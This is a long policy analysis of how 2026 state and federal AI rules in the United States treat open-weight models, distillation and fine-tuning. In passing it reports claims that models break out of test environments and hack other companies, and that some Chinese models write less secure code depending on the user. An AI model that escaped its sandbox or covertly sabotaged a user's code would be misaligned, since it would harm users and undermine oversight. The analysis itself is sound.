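The basic facts are the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the supported languages and types of output, the intended uses, and any restrictions on use. They are easy to provide because a developer can put them in the model card it would probably publish anyway.

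The smaller developers' duties are also hard to enforce, because both states allow their attorneys general to seek civil penalties only from large frontier developers. A start-up that trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and published none of the basic facts would be breaking the law, but it wouldn't face a fine under these provisions.

### New York adopts California's definitions

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it. She signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

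Law firms have given conflicting accounts of what happened to the distillation clause. Loring (2026) wrote in *New York's RAISE Act* that the final law would still cover distilled models, and warned companies with more than $500 million in revenue to check whether they had distilled anything from models like GPT-4 or Claude. Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law* also defines a frontier model in two alternative ways. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives only the 10^26 test and doesn't mention distillation.

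Morrison Foerster is right. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeals and replaces the whole article that legislators passed in June 2025. The new article doesn't use the term "knowledge distillation", and its only test for a frontier model is California's. Loring published his account on January 2, before legislators introduced the amendment. Parts of his account, such as the annual audits and a distillation clause with no $5 million floor, match the March 2025 bill better than the one passed in June.

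In both states, a distilled model now counts as a frontier model only if its own training took more than 10^26 operations. The teacher's compute doesn't count, because the definitions include only the original training run and later changes to the same model. A large company could train a model with 10^27 operations, distil it into a $50 million student, and publish the student's weights. Neither law would require the company to publish a report on the student or apply its framework to it. Under New York's June 2025 text, the company would have had to write a protocol for the student and test it for critical harms if the student was about as capable as its teacher.

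The distillation clause was also the only part of either law that applied to a model because of its capabilities rather than the compute or money that went into it. Very capable models, distilled or not, can fall below the remaining threshold, as most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models do.

Dropping the $100 million compute-cost test made the law stricter in another way, because a model trained with more than 10^26 operations is now a frontier model no matter how cheap computing becomes.

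For developers of open models, the bigger change may be that New York dropped its rule against deploying a model that poses an unreasonable risk. The AI Alliance's strongest objection was to that rule. New York replaced it with California's requirement that large developers publish a framework and follow it. The state can penalise a developer for failing to follow its own framework, but not merely for releasing weights that turn out to be dangerous.

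The two laws now cover nearly the same developers. *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, by Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, finds two differences in scope. New York exempts universities engaged in academic research, and its law applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. New York also requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

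That office can write rules to implement the law and add reporting requirements, but the text does not clearly allow it to restore the distillation clause. Starting in 2028, it must produce annual reports, in which it can recommend changes. California's Department of Technology will make recommendations about the definitions starting in January 2027, but only the Legislature can change them.

Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Legislators in California and New York included audits in earlier drafts of their laws but removed them.

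### What the revenue test does for open models

The revenue test does little for hobbyists, academics and small firms, because the compute test already exempts them. A group that has never spent about $100 million on training has no duties under SB 53, whatever its revenue. The revenue test matters only to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and earn $500 million or less.

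The companies that benefit from the revenue test have already trained a model at the threshold, which makes the usual argument for the test less convincing. The committee wanted to spare small start-ups, and Anthropic, which supported SB 53, wrote that smaller companies "are less likely to develop powerful models", which is true of small companies in general. But a company that can find $100 million for a training run can probably find $1 million to assess the risks, although it may have trouble hiring people who know how.

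Investment doesn't count as revenue, so a laboratory could raise $2 billion, spend $300 million training a model, publish the weights for free, and still count as small. It would have to publish the basic facts and report serious incidents, but it wouldn't have to assess whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon. A minority investor's revenue would count only if the investor controlled the laboratory. Because the test uses the previous calendar year's revenue, a company that grew from $200 million in 2026 to $3 billion in 2027 would still count as small until January 2028.

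Publishing weights for free makes it easier to stay under the revenue threshold, since a laboratory that gives its model away has less to sell. In practice, the test favours independent laboratories that release open models over a company like Meta, whose advertising revenue makes it a large developer whatever it charges for its models. If Meta and a start-up below the threshold published equally capable models, only Meta would have to publish a risk assessment, even though anyone could fine-tune either model and neither developer could recall its own.

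After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a working group led by Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed that bill, and two other experts. SB 53 was supposed to follow the group's advice. The group suggested using compute as a first filter to find developers that might need closer scrutiny. The committee cited this advice when it proposed adding a second threshold, and it chose revenue, at a level Anthropic had mentioned in its own proposal. But the group had also cautioned against thresholds based on the developer, such as revenue, because small organisations can build influential and risky models, and because such thresholds may catch huge companies that are only experimenting with AI.

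SB 53 avoids the second problem by requiring both tests, since a bank that is only experimenting won't reach 10^26 operations. It doesn't avoid the first. The trade groups quoted the working group's warning in their objection and asked legislators to focus on "model risk, not developer size". They represent many of the companies that the revenue test singles out, so they had an interest in the outcome, but their objection may still be right.

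They and the working group both cited DeepSeek as a small company with a powerful model, but it was a poor example. The reported cost of DeepSeek's V3, under $6 million, corresponds to less than 6 × 10^24 operations at the one-dollar rate. Even if the true cost were ten times higher, V3 would fall below 10^26 operations, so SB 53 would not have covered it with or without a revenue test. DeepSeek is better evidence that the compute threshold misses capable models.

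California legislators seem to have knowingly accepted the risk of leaving out less wealthy developers. The July draft would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer. But if the attorney general found that less wealthy developers could create a substantial catastrophic risk, he or she would have had to report this to the Legislature and could not have added those developers without a new law.

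New York's original test handled the well-funded laboratory better. It was based on what a developer had spent training frontier models, so the start-up with the $300 million model would have qualified as a large developer even before it had customers. The test also would not have covered the veterinary firm. Switching to revenue made compliance simpler for companies that operate in both states, but it excused that start-up from assessing its model's risks.

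## The White House exemption for American open-weight models

In August 2026, the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing powerful AI models before release. The framework excludes open-weight models, however much they cost to train. By contrast, neither California nor New York exempts developers who publish their models' weights, and the EU's open-source exemptions don't cover models with systemic risk.

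### What the framework asks for

The framework follows the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. Agencies had 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would set a threshold on that test and designate any model above it a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to design a framework through which a developer could ask whether its model was covered. The developer could also give the government access for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company, and help choose "trusted partners" for early access.

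Early access matters because a model that finds software flaws is useful both to the people who run a hospital's computers and to people who want to break into them. If the hospital gets the model first, it can fix the flaws before criminals find them.

The order does not distinguish between open and closed models. It states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

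The distinction appeared on August 4, when officials described the finished framework to AI companies. The White House doesn't plan to publish it, so nearly everything outsiders know about it comes from people who attended the meetings or heard about them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers a model only if it is closed, has state-of-the-art abilities and poses a risk to national security. The framework doesn't make clear what counts as state of the art or as a national security risk. During the review the developer would limit its own employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log who used it.

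*White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google will probably have to take part, while Meta and SpaceX might not. The programme is voluntary, but executives told the *Wall Street Journal* that skipping the review would be risky, especially if safety concerns came up afterwards.

Ramkumar describes the exemption as covering open models made by American companies. The Standard's *White House spares Chinese developed open weight AI models* reports that Chinese open-weight models are outside the testing too. The framework relies on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the American government, so it could hardly have covered Chinese models.

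### An exemption that depends on distribution

Unlike a spending threshold, the White House exemption depends only on how a developer distributes the model. Suppose an American company spends $1 billion training a model that hacks better than any other. Under the framework, the government invites the company to submit the model for testing if it sells access through an API, but asks nothing of it if it posts the weights for anyone to download. The weights are the same either way, and the company can choose between the two options as late as the day before release.

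The framework covers only models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, so an open model with ordinary ability would fall outside it even without the exemption. The exemption therefore matters only for state-of-the-art open models, which an order about advanced hacking ability has most reason to cover.

Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once it has been released. On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, including foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). It couldn't have obeyed the order if it had published the weights.

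According to Axios, the framework also states that nothing in it restricts open models after release. The government has no practical way to recall released models, so this provision matters far less than the exemption from testing before release, when a bad result could still persuade a developer to wait.

The exemption can also reverse the usual positions of the original developer and the fine-tuner. Suppose a security start-up downloads the billion-dollar model, spends $4,200 making it slightly better at breaking into networks, and sells access through an API. The start-up's version is closed and state of the art, so it appears to meet the definition of a covered model. The company that trained and published the base model is exempt. Under SB 1047 the company would have had the duties and the start-up none. (The veterinary firm also keeps its version private, but a model tuned on clinical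 notes is unlikely to set records for hacking.)

One reasonable argument for treating open models differently is that the government can download and test them on the day they come out without asking, whereas it needs a company's cooperation to examine an unreleased closed model. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) says open availability can make evaluation easier but can also make a capable model harder to control. With testing only after release, hospitals would also get the model no earlier than attackers, and if the NSA found something alarming a week later, it could warn people but not withdraw the model.

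### Whether the exemption still stands

At the August 4 meeting, officials told companies that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, according to Mitchell's *Daily Signal* article *SCOOP* (2026). About a week later, a White House official told *WIRED* to expect the extension within months. *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026), a Chinese summary of the *WIRED* report by 凤凰网科技, says open models would come under the framework once they matched the frontier abilities of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

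When that happens depends on how the gap is measured. In October 2026 Epoch AI put open-weight models six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity. Anthropic's customers were using Mythos 5 by June 12, so with that lag an open model would match it in hacking between mid-December 2026 and mid-January 2027. The gap is smaller on general benchmarks. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from Artificial Analysis scores that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. With a three-month lag, an open model would have matched Mythos 5 in September. The cybersecurity estimate is more relevant because the order is about hacking, but by either measure the official's condition has already been met or soon will be.

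The White House does not appear to have announced an extension by early December 2026, so the exemption probably still stood, though outsiders can't be sure. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy favours the biggest laboratories, which have seen the terms. The same month, the administration reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for key documents under the Freedom of Information Act, but it later declined to hand them over (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

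This secrecy is a particular problem for open-weight developers because officials mostly left them out of the August previews. If the exemption ended, a small laboratory might not find out until the government called.

### The case from competition with China

Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the administration wants to keep AI from creating unsustainable security risks without regulating so heavily that the United States loses the technology race to Beijing. American companies lead in closed models but not in open ones. Raschka calculated that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the closed frontier, twice as far behind as Kimi.

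On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on the spread of Chinese open-weight models among American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor. The chairs found that companies choose these models because they work well and are cheap and easy to customise, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026). They called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They want the government to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models to replace them.

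Supporters of the exemption can argue that it improves safety. If a month of government testing delays American open models, or discourages companies from making them, more businesses will build on Chinese models such as Kimi and Qwen. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, an October 2026 paper from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, cites independent tests that found Chinese models far easier to jailbreak and hijack than American ones. It also reports that several Chinese models write less secure code depending on who the user is. A bank that replaced one of these models with an American one would probably be safer, even if no official had tested the American model for hacking ability.

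The delay from testing looks modest. If every American open model waited the full 30 days, the best one would trail Kimi by about four months instead of three. The extra month would hurt because models go out of date so quickly, but most of the gap would exist without testing. The framework is also voluntary, so a developer that couldn't wait could decline testing.

The exemption may hurt the companies it spares. If only closed models can get the government's approval, cautious customers may avoid open models because they lack that approval, even when they cost less. 凤凰网科技 reports that some officials worried this would discourage American companies from developing open models, although they also admitted privately that a 30-day test could hold the technology back. A voluntary test for open-weight developers would avoid the first problem with few drawbacks, and it is hard to see why the White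 House did not offer one.

Competition with China may not be the main motive for the exemption. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration "seems more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Open models limit what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can charge, which is a good reason to want more of them but a weak reason to leave the strongest ones untested.

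### What the exemption does about Chinese models

American testing rules don't bind Moonshot or Alibaba, which weakens the case for testing American open models. Suppose the NSA found that a new Nvidia model was dangerously good at hacking, and Nvidia agreed not to publish it. If Moonshot released a model equally good at hacking five weeks later, the test would have delayed the danger by five weeks. Hospitals and banks could use that time to patch their systems, but the delay would be much less valuable than preventing the danger.

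Exempting American models doesn't remove Chinese ones from anybody's computer, which undermines the claim that the exemption makes people safer. More American open models can reduce the risks that businesses run by using Chinese models, such as insecure code, because a company choosing a model for customer service may switch to an American one out of concern for its data. But a criminal who wants a model for ransomware will download whichever hacks best, so having more American models can't reduce the risk from misuse.

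Supporters' better argument is that an American model three months behind Kimi adds little marginal risk as long as attackers can freely download Kimi itself. This is probably true of most American open models today, if the ranking on general benchmarks also holds for hacking. But the policy is meant to put American models ahead. If it succeeds, the most capable open model will be American, its release will give attackers capabilities they didn't have, and under the exemption nobody in government will have tested it first.

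Distillation makes it harder to maintain the distinction between tested closed models and untested open ones. Axios reports that senior officials have complained more loudly about Chinese companies training their models on the outputs of American ones. After a closed American model goes through the full 30-day review, a Chinese laboratory could distil some of its abilities into a model that it publishes without any review.

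Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, told Axios that the treatment of open models could help Chinese open-source companies. Those companies can release models whenever they like, while American companies with competing closed models wait up to a month. The exemption puts American open models on equal terms with Chinese ones, but closed American models, which remain ahead of both, still face the delay.

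### Testing before a scheduled release

The Manhattan Institute proposes a way to get more American open-weight models without exempting them from testing. The leading AI companies have asked Congress for an antitrust safe harbor, which would legally protect competitors that cooperate against security threats such as the theft and distillation of their models. Under the proposal, any company that claimed this protection would have to publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

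Predictability matters to the plan because American companies currently decide on open releases one at a time, and a business can't rely on a model that may never have a successor. The leading companies don't release even their older models' weights, partly because they fear distillation. The safe harbor would help them combat distillation in return for releasing weights.

This plan reverses the White House's order, since the evaluation comes before publication, and it applies the evaluation to open models in particular. The evaluation would be of little use unless the evaluators also fine-tuned the model as an attacker would, and a fixed schedule would put pressure on them to pass it. An older model is safer to publish because attackers already have similar ones and defenders have had time to adapt, but a company that published six-month-old models would only match Ergo. To beat Kimi on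 capability, it would have to publish models less than about three months old, which would give up much of that safety margin. The plan might still work commercially if businesses will accept somewhat weaker models from a supplier they trust.

It would also bind only the companies that wanted the safe harbor. A company that could fight distillation on its own, or that didn't mind it, could keep publishing untested models under the White House exemption.

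### Control after publication

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints. A developer's website is no longer a chokepoint once other people have copied the model file.

Hosting is a more promising place to intervene. The largest open models need far more computing power than most offices own, so many businesses rent access from a company that runs the model for them. The Manhattan Institute lists Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks among these hosts. Axios reports that in 2025 the administration considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they could guarantee the models' security and accept liability for any breach. The Commerce Department also considered putting Chinese developers on its Entity List, which would in effect have cut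 off American access without a licence. The House chairs' proposed ban on Chinese models in federal contract work would instead use the government's power as a customer.

The government could apply similar rules to a dangerous American open model, and companies like Airbnb or DoorDash would probably comply because they have lawyers and want to protect their reputations. The rules would be much less effective against a hacker who rents bare chips from a cloud company and loads the weights himself, because the company may not know which model he is running. A hacker with his own chips, or a host in another country, could ignore the rules entirely.

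## Fine-tuning and open weights in the 2026 bills before Congress

The White House framework is voluntary and excludes open-weight models. Members of Congress have drafted three bills that would make oversight compulsory, but none is law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Trahan has since revised it. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on December 2, according to Targeted News Service, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act a day later. This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so supporters will probably have to introduce all three in the next one.

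### Who the FRONTIER Act covers

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations for a frontier model. It also counts compute in nearly the same way, adding any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other substantial modification" by the developer to the original training run. Developers above that threshold fall into three levels, depending on their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* sets out what each level must do:

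| Level | Thresholds | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also had over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year; register with the government |
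| Very large frontier developer | Also had over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Retain a licensed outside organisation to assess its safeguards continuously |

Spending on fine-tuning counts towards the FRONTIER Act's thresholds, along with spending on development, training, modification, security and evaluation. The total covers all of a company's AI work, so the veterinary firm would have to repeat its $4,200 project about 238,000 times in three years to reach $1 billion. Even then, it would have no duties unless it had trained a frontier model. The thresholds determine only how many duties a company has once it has passed the compute test, whereas SB 1047's $10 million threshold helped determine who was responsible for a particular modified model.

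Spending on security and evaluation also counts toward the total, so a laboratory that had spent $980 million could become a large developer by spending another $20 million on safety testers. Safety testing is an odd expense to count against a company, though few companies would skip it for that reason.

The totals also include a company's affiliates, but the definition of an affiliate seems to contain a drafting mistake. It covers companies that control one another "through an intermediary" and omits direct control. Under a literal reading, a rich parent company could keep its revenue and spending out of a laboratory's total by owning the laboratory directly.

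Compared with California's $500 million revenue test, the July text would cover some poorer companies and release some richer ones. Suppose each of these companies has trained a model above 10^26 operations:

| Company | Large in California? | Large under the FRONTIER Act? |
|---|---|---|
| $600 million in revenue last year, $700 million of AI spending in three years | Yes | No |
| $20 million in revenue each year, $1.5 billion of AI spending in three years | No | Yes |
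| No revenue, $3 billion of AI spending in three years | No | No |

The second company might be a laboratory that gives its weights away and sells a little support. California would let it publish a model without a safety framework, while the FRONTIER Act would require one. The third company would be exempt under both. Under the FRONTIER Act, the totals would also be checked on the first day of every month, so a fast-growing company couldn't still count as small until the next calendar year, as it can in California.

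In a release from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, Representative Franklin defended these thresholds, arguing that tying coverage to substantial AI investment lets smaller innovators build technology instead of dealing with federal red tape. This is a fair argument for reserving audits for large developers, but a weaker one for exempting a company with $3 billion to spend.

### Whether a fine-tuner becomes a frontier developer

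The July text of the FRONTIER Act is less clear than California's SB 53 about people who fine-tune someone else's frontier model. SB 53's test is whether a person "has used, or intends to use" 10^26 operations. The FRONTIER Act covers an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" that meets the 10^26 test, and that quantity includes the original training run.

On the more natural reading, a company must have used that much compute itself, so the veterinary firm, which used 1/24,000 of it, has no duties. But a regulator could argue that the firm trained a frontier model, because it changed the weights of one, and that the compute from the original run counts toward the firm's total. California's drafters left less room for that argument.

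The mistake would also cost the firm more under the FRONTIER Act than in California, which can't seek civil penalties from smaller frontier developers. The Act's summary describes penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day for breaking its transparency and reporting rules, and doesn't limit them to larger companies. Congress could remove the doubt by stating that a developer counts only its own compute.

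If it did, it would also copy the gap in California's law that arises when two companies build a frontier model one after the other and neither uses enough compute to be a frontier developer.

### Publishing weights as a "substantial modification"

If a company that sells access to a frontier model through an API decides to publish the model's weights, the release could be a "substantial modification" under the July text. The term means a significant change in how a model is deployed that calls for an assessment of catastrophic risk, and the definition lists releasing a model weight and enabling a new fine-tuning capability as examples. The company wouldn't need permission to release the weights, but it would have to publish a new transparency report, including its risk assessments, before or when it did so.

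The White House framework takes nearly the opposite approach to publishing weights, since a company that does so is no longer covered at all. A transparency report is a much lighter requirement than a government test, but it would at least make the company explain why it thought the weights were safe to release.

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have 180 days after enactment to issue regulations setting the criteria for a substantial modification. These regulations could reintroduce an exemption threshold for fine-tuning, for example by excluding changes made with less than 1% of a model's original compute. But the definition of a substantial modification concerns how a model is deployed, and a third party who fine-tunes a downloaded copy may change its behaviour without changing how it is deployed. The Under Secretary therefore probably could not use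 the definition to set a general threshold for spending on fine-tuning.

The main safety duty for large developers is the framework, under which they must decide which capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, check whether each frontier model has them, and use the results in deciding whether to deploy it. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. As in California, an honest assessment of an open model would have to consider foreseeable fine-tuning, but the text doesn't specify how much fine-tuning the developer must try.

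The July text is also ambiguous about marginal risk. One clause covers help with making a weapon only if that help "is not publicly available". Another excludes public information only if people can get it from something other than a foundation model. Suppose an American company wants to publish a model that gives the same help with a cyberweapon as Kimi, which anyone can download. Under the first clause, the help might already count as publicly available, in which case the new model would add no catastrophic risk. Under the second, the company would have to ignore Kimi and compare its model with books and search engines. The second clause looks more specific and would probably prevail for information, but it is less clear whether it would also apply to a model that carries out part of an attack.

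Very large developers face a test that could favour open release. Their outside assessors must judge whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering both probability and size. Cheaper products and better research would count as benefits. If a company expected $30 billion of benefits from publishing a model and a 1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster, the expected loss would be $10 billion and the release would pass. Both estimates would be guesses, though, and the company would have a strong incentive to overstate the benefits.

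### What happens after release

The July text would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only after a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million per violation per day.

An order could stop a company from publishing weights or make it take down its own download page, but it would not affect copies on other people's machines. It also applies to frontier developers, so the Secretary might have no power over a third party whose fine-tuned version of an open model posed the danger. The same section is the only means for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Read literally, it could prevent another agency from ordering the third party to stop on those grounds, although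 prosecutors could still bring criminal charges.

The incident-reporting rules create a different problem for companies that publish weights. California requires developers to report an unauthorised modification of a model's weights only if it results in death or injury. The FRONTIER Act has no such condition. A developer whose licence allows every kind of modification would still have no unauthorised modifications to report. But if the licence prohibits removing safeguards, anyone who removes them makes an unauthorised modification, and the developer might have to report each case it learns about. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, notes that the Act gives developers 72 hours to report, down from 15 days in the sponsors' earlier draft. A company could avoid this reporting by dropping the prohibition from its licence, an incentive the sponsors presumably did not intend.

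### Thresholds that can only rise

The Under Secretary could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to review them at least every two years and publish a decision on whether an increase was warranted. Any increase would take effect at least 180 days after the final regulation.

This limit conflicts with the instructions for setting the thresholds. The Under Secretary is supposed to choose thresholds that cover the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest, taking account of better algorithms and hardware. Better hardware makes 10^26 operations cheaper, so more companies reach the threshold, which may be a reason to raise it. Better algorithms also make a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations more dangerous than it used to be, which is a reason to lower the threshold,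 but the Under Secretary could only raise it.

SB 1047 would have let California's agency raise or lower the bill's compute thresholds, but not its dollar thresholds. Under the FRONTIER Act, if government scientists found that an open-weight model below 10^26 operations could help someone build a biological weapon, Congress would have to pass a new law to bring similar models under the rules.

### The June draft and Trahan's revision

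The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a draft that Trahan and Obernolte released in June. Under that draft, a company needed more than $50 million in gross revenue to count as a frontier developer at all. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists this as a difference from the state laws, which use revenue only to identify large developers.

Another LessWrong post, *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, objected that the revenue floor would exempt big developers with no revenue yet, such as Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence. The same floor would have exempted a lab that spent $1 billion on a model and gave the weights away. In July the sponsors moved the $50 million test up to the large-developer level. A lab with no revenue would now have to publish a transparency report and report incidents, but it still wouldn't need a framework or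 an audit.

The June draft would also have overridden AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In an FAQ, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) noted that the law has no size threshold and raised the question of its effect on open-source developers. The law could in principle apply to a firm of six people, so overriding it might have mattered more to small fine-tuners than anything in the rules on frontier models. The July bill is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and the summary doesn't list AB 2013 as a target.

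Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that Trahan's revised bill would no longer override stronger state laws. They also report that the bill sets no binding federal safety standards, and that Obernolte is not formally on it, though he and Trahan are still talking. They mention no change to its treatment of fine-tuning or published weights. Dropping the override still matters to downstream developers, because states could set their own fine-tuning thresholds or require original developers to test how easily outsiders could remove a model's safeguards. A developer might then have to work out which of several thresholds it had crossed.

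### Permission and liability in the SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act goes much further. Hashim and colleagues report that it would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

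Critics including Jacob Robinson say the draft would require developers to get permission to publish weights and make them liable for versions that other people have fine-tuned. The first claim looks right in practice if publishing weights counts as external deployment, as it does in SB 53 and the July FRONTIER Act. Developers would then have to pass a test before release, and an official could block the release, which is very close to requiring permission. Companies that sell access through an API would face the same requirement, so the draft wouldn't single out open models.

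The standards could still affect developers of open and closed models differently. If a standard required only that a model refuse to help with weapons, an open model could pass even though someone could later train the refusals away. If it required that the model stay safe after such training, some models might qualify for sale through an API but not for publication. The second standard fits the danger better. It would also give evaluators the decision that SB 1047 left to companies and courts.

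The claim about liability is harder to assess because Hashim and colleagues' description leaves two important questions open. The first is who counts as the developer of a fine-tuned copy. If the veterinary firm's version accidentally deletes another company's records, the developer could be either the firm or the company that trained the base model. SB 1047 dealt with this by defining derivatives, and the SAFE AI Act would need something similar.

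The rule's scope also depends on whose intentions count. A criminal who fine-tunes a model to break into banks and then tells it to do so gets the action he intended, so a rule about unintended actions may not apply. If the original developer's intentions count instead, almost any misuse is unintended and the developer's liability becomes enormous. The narrower reading seems more likely, because the rule would then cover AI agents that do damage nobody asked for, which ordinary negligence law handles badly.

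A broad reading would hurt developers of open models most. Suppose outsiders make 20,000 versions of a model, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of causing $10 million of damage. The expected cost is

20,000 × (1 ÷ 10,000) × $10 million = $20 million.

A company selling access through an API could raise its prices to cover liability costs and close dangerous accounts. A company that gave the weights away could do neither, and its liability costs would grow with the model's popularity. But someone has to bear the victims' losses, and many fine-tuners could never pay for them.

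In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs argued for the bill on the general grounds that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies. Maloy, another sponsor, said that companies should show "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. Her argument is especially strong for open weights, because nobody can reverse their wide use. Jacobs also praised the bill's emergency authority to stop dangerous models, but like the FRONTIER Act's, that authority is weaker once people have copied the weights.

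The announcement doesn't address the critics' objection about open models. Beyer did say the sponsors were still seeking feedback on the text, and they could answer much of the objection by stating how far liability extends to modified copies. They have some time, since Hashim and colleagues report that most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months. Open-weight models are improving quickly enough that developers could release several more generations before the tests began.

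### Prior approval in the MONITOR Act

In a press release carried by Targeted News Service on December 3, Schiff's office described the MONITOR Act as oversight for the most advanced and most dangerous AI development. The bill would create a licensing regime requiring developers of advanced models to get approval before release. Independent verification organisations would do the evaluations, as under Trahan's bill.

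An open-weight release would presumably need approval like any other. A regulator that approves a model behind an API can monitor how it is used and reverse the decision, but approving the publication of weights is a permanent decision about every later use of them, including fine-tuning by people the regulator will never hear of. A careful regulator would demand more evidence before approving an open-weight release, and a cautious one might never approve one for the strongest models.

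If approval covers a model and every version later made from it, anyone can turn an approved model into a dangerous one without seeking new approval. If each substantially changed version needs new approval, the veterinary firm might have to apply before selling its software, which would cost far more than $4,200. Requiring new approval only above a threshold, such as the EU's one third or SB 1047's $10 million, would spare the firm but leave cheap modifications unchecked.

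Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. That is a reasonable description for closed models, whose developers already feel pressure to submit them for testing, but not for open-weight models, which the White House exempts. Unless Schiff's bill has a similar exemption, developers of open-weight models would go from no review to compulsory approval.

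### Who answers for a stranger's fine-tune

A stranger might use a veterinary firm's version of a model to write malware that costs a hospital $40 million, and the stranger might have no money to cover the loss.

The July FRONTIER Act would give the hospital nothing directly. The damage is far below $1 billion, so it wouldn't count as a catastrophe, and the summary describes penalties for breaking the Act's rules but no compensation for victims. The bill would leave generally applicable state laws in place, so the hospital could sue the developer or the firm for negligence. It would have to show that one of them failed to take reasonable care and that this failure led to the attack.

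Trahan's separate proposal, the CLAIM Act, might help. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, Wu (2026) reported in October in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. If the act treats the firm as a developer too, the hospital could sue two companies, but only one of them could pay $40 million.

Under the SAFE AI Act, the hospital's claim would depend on what counts as an unintended action. The stranger asked for malware and got it, so the liability rule may not apply. The hospital would have a better claim if the firm's version had attacked the hospital's computers without anyone asking, but it would still have to show that the original developer is responsible for the firm's changes.

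Hashim and colleagues describe no comparable liability rule in the MONITOR Act. The hospital would probably have to rely on negligence law again, and the original developer could point out that the government had approved its model. American courts usually treat compliance with a safety rule as evidence, but not proof, of reasonable care, so approval would help the developer without fully protecting it.

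| Proposal | Who considers the risk before release | Who might pay the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | The original developer, with outside assessors if it is very large | Anyone a court finds negligent |
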